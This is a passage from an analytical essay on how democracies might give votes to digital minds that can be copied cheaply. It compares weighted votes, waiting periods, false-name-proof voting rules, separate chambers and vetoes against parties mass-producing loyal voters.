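Votes of reduced weight wouldn't require officials to decide which minds were copies of each other. Schwitzgebel considers a society that concludes a certain kind of AI system has a 15% chance of deserving the full rights of a person. It might give each such system 15% of a human vote. In the two-party model, if each voter cost $100 to make, the equivalent of a full vote would cost about $667, so neither party would make any voters. But if the cost of a voter fell to $50, the equivalent of a full vote would cost about $333, and the race would start again.

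| Rule | Votes held by 40 million copies | Cost of one more vote at $100 a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 40 million | $100 |
| Votes weighted at 15% | 6 million | $667 |
| Square root of group size | About 6,300 | About $1.3 million |
| One shared vote | 1 | More copies add nothing |
| No vote | 0 | More copies add nothing |

Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise. The society in his example believes that these systems probably don't deserve a person's rights but might deserve full equality, which is different from believing that they deserve 15% of those rights. If they are persons, a 15% vote makes them second-class citizens, and if they aren't, it gives political power to machines with no interests to protect. He adds that 15% votes could "wreak havoc" if there were enough of these voters. At that weight, forty million copies would have six million votes, enough to overturn a human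 lead of four million.

A deeper problem is that the weight would serve two purposes that can conflict. To reflect moral uncertainty, it should rise as the evidence that digital minds are persons improves, but to prevent an arms race, it should fall as copies get cheaper. If new research raised the probability of personhood to 60% and the weight rose to match, a $100 voter would cost only $167 per full vote. The country would have to choose between keeping the weight lower than the evidence supports and letting the parties start buying voters.

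Schwitzgebel suggests not creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. This would remove the reason for fractional votes but wouldn't prevent a race to create voters. If companies made only minds that everyone recognised as persons, each of those minds would have a strong claim to a full vote.

In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo worries that weighted votes could create "perverse hierarchies", in which humans value humans more than AI systems and AI systems do the opposite. Digital minds could also gain a majority despite having less weight. If the electorate included 100 million humans and each digital vote counted for 15% of a human vote, this would take about 667 million digital minds. They could then elect a government that raised their weight or reduced that of humans.

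Sebo also thinks the right weighting depends on what voting is for. If elections are meant to find the truth, identical copies add little, as Condorcet's result implies. If they are meant to count preferences, each mind's preference counts even when a million others share it. The second view fits ordinary elections better, since nobody discounts the votes of a village where everyone agrees. An argument for giving copies less than a full vote therefore has to rely on the danger of manufactured majorities, not just on the copies being identical.

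### Making new voters wait

A waiting period raises the price of a copy's vote, but the copy still gets a full vote when the period ends. At $33 a year, a mind would have to run for just over fifteen years before its first vote cost more than $500. If elections were close enough for a vote to be worth $5,000, the wait would have to exceed 150 years for the vote to cost more than it was worth.

Even the fifteen-year figure is too low if each copy can vote in several elections, because a copy that costs more than its first vote is worth can pay for itself with later votes. At 5% interest, a copy that waits eighteen years to vote becomes profitable after about three elections.

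A contributor to *Ideas wanted* points out that even short waits would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. The same discussion compares the wait to childhood, since parents can teach a child their values but the child can't vote for eighteen years.

Childhood is a poor comparison because children need those years to grow up, while a copy of an adult mind is already mature when it is made. Immigration is a closer match. Many countries make immigrants wait five or ten years for citizenship, so a similar wait for digital minds would be easier to defend than an eighteen-year one, though it would do less to deter parties from mass-producing voters. A long wait could also amount to a permanent ban, because most digital minds would be gone before they could vote if owners replaced their digital workers with newer ones every few years. Shulman and Bostrom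 expect economic pressure to encourage such replacement.

### Voting rules that ignore extra votes

Each of these schemes requires officials to decide who is digital or which minds are copies. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether a voting rule could work without such checks, mainly for online polls, where one person can vote under many names. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under other identities, and they say it satisfies participation if nobody ever gains by not voting.

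Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that if voters can rank the options in any order, without ties, no rule with both properties can treat all the options alike (neutrality).

The two-candidate case shows why. Suppose a candidate has at least one vote and needs one more to win. Her supporter could cast that extra vote under a false name. To prevent this, the result must depend only on whether each candidate has any votes, not on how many. When both have some, the same candidate must always win, so the rule favours one of them in advance.

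One way to remove the advantage of mass-producing voters is to reject any proposal that even one voter opposes. Forty million loyal copies would then have no more power than one person with the same opinion. But 100 million humans who agreed with each other would also have no more power than one person, and a single unreasonable voter could block a law that everyone else wanted.

Adding chance to the voting rule doesn't help much. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied neutral rules that use chance. The most responsive one he found picks two options at random and selects the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. In any real election between two parties, some voters would disagree, so the coin would decide the winner.

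Bonifacio and Fioravanti found that more is possible when voters choose a set of things, such as which projects to approve, instead of a single winner. If each voter's opinion of one project doesn't depend on which others go ahead, some rules can satisfy both properties, treat all the projects alike and allow any set of them to be the result. One such rule approves every project that at least one voter wants. It might suit a committee deciding which books to put in a library, but it couldn't choose a government or keep within a budget.

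These results assume that extra votes are free. Liad Wagman and Conitzer studied extra votes that cost something. A rule can then respond to how many votes each option gets, as long as no extra vote raises a voter's chance of getting the result he wants by more than the vote costs him. With two options, their best rule becomes almost certain to choose the majority's favourite as the electorate grows. It is much less reliable if it must also withstand groups whose members share the cost of extra votes.

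Suppose winning an election is worth $10 billion to a political party and an extra vote costs $100. The party has no financial incentive to create voters only if each vote raises its chance of winning by no more than one in 100 million. Under that limit, a party that led by four million votes would have only a 54% chance of taking office, so most elections would be decided largely by chance.

Digital voters also differ from the extra names in an online poll because those names are fictions, while forty million digital voters could be real individuals who would pass any identity check. A rule that gave their numbers no weight would then be ignoring real voters.

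### Ideas for emulated minds

Some proposals start from Robin Hanson's work on a society of emulated human brains. Hanson has separately proposed futarchy, in which citizens vote on the government's goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* notes that the vote on values would still need fixing. Each new copy of a digital voter would add a full vote on the country's goals, and a party could make voters loyal to its goals instead of its candidates.

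Another contributor asks whether a mind that runs ten times as fast as a human should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would feel like forty years to it. One reply is that this would give more power to the rich, who can afford the speed. Weighting votes by speed would also do nothing to stop an arms race, because if the cost of running a mind rises roughly in proportion to its speed, a party could buy ten ordinary voters or one fast voter with ten votes for about the same price.

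A stranger proposal in *Ideas wanted* would replace elected leaders with a representative made from citizens' memories. Everyone would contribute some experiences, such as poverty or the loss of a child, and the system would merge duplicates. Copies of one mind would share most of their memories, so making more of them would add little. But a party could give each copy different experiences, perhaps in a simulation, and whoever decided which memories counted as duplicates would have enormous power. Citizens would also need a way to remove a representative they disliked, as elections allow them to do now.

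### Separate chambers, reserved seats and vetoes

Humans and digital minds could also elect different parts of a legislature. If humans always chose half the seats, making more copies of digital minds wouldn't reduce that share, even if digital minds outnumbered humans a hundred to one. Similarly, Slovenia's Italian and Hungarian minorities each elect one of the 90 members of the National Assembly, regardless of their size.

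Fixing the shares protects humans as a group, but it doesn't stop parties from competing for the digital seats, and it could make the race worse. Suppose a million independent digital minds elect a separate chamber, neither party ever leads among them by more than 100,000 votes, and controlling the chamber is worth $2 billion. By the formula in the two-party model, an extra loyal voter would be worth $10,000, compared with $500 in the mixed electorate. A country with a digital chamber would still need some other rule, such as shared votes, for electing it.

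Under a human veto, a law would need a majority of all votes and also the support of most human voters, or of most of the members they elected. Copies could then help to block a law but couldn't impose one on humans who opposed it. The veto is less useful for choosing a government, because somebody has to govern even if the two majorities disagree, and the digital votes would have no effect if the human choice always prevailed.

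Digital minds could have a narrower veto of their own. In Slovenia, parliament can't pass a law that concerns only the rights of the Italian or Hungarian minority without the consent of that minority's representative. Digital minds could have the same power over laws on deletion, forced retraining or the ownership of their hardware, while only humans elected the government. A party would gain much less by manufacturing digital voters, because their votes wouldn't put it in office. The minds would have some protection but no say over taxes, war or schools, and Emma could reasonably argue that these affect her too.

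It might also be hard to say who belongs in which electorate. *Artificial Persons* asks whether humans and artificial persons would live under one constitution or relate more like separate peoples, and whether a human could choose to join the artificial persons. A citizen who became an emulation and moved to the digital roll would lose part of her vote because she was now made of a different material. If she stayed on the human roll, the state would have to decide what happened to her vote when she copied herself.

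A large digital population might also want to remove any of these protections. A constitution could require human consent to change the reserved seats or the veto, but it would still depend on courts and officials to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one approach may be to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve protections for humans. This would mean mass-producing minds with a designed political loyalty, and the government of the day would probably have a large say in the design.
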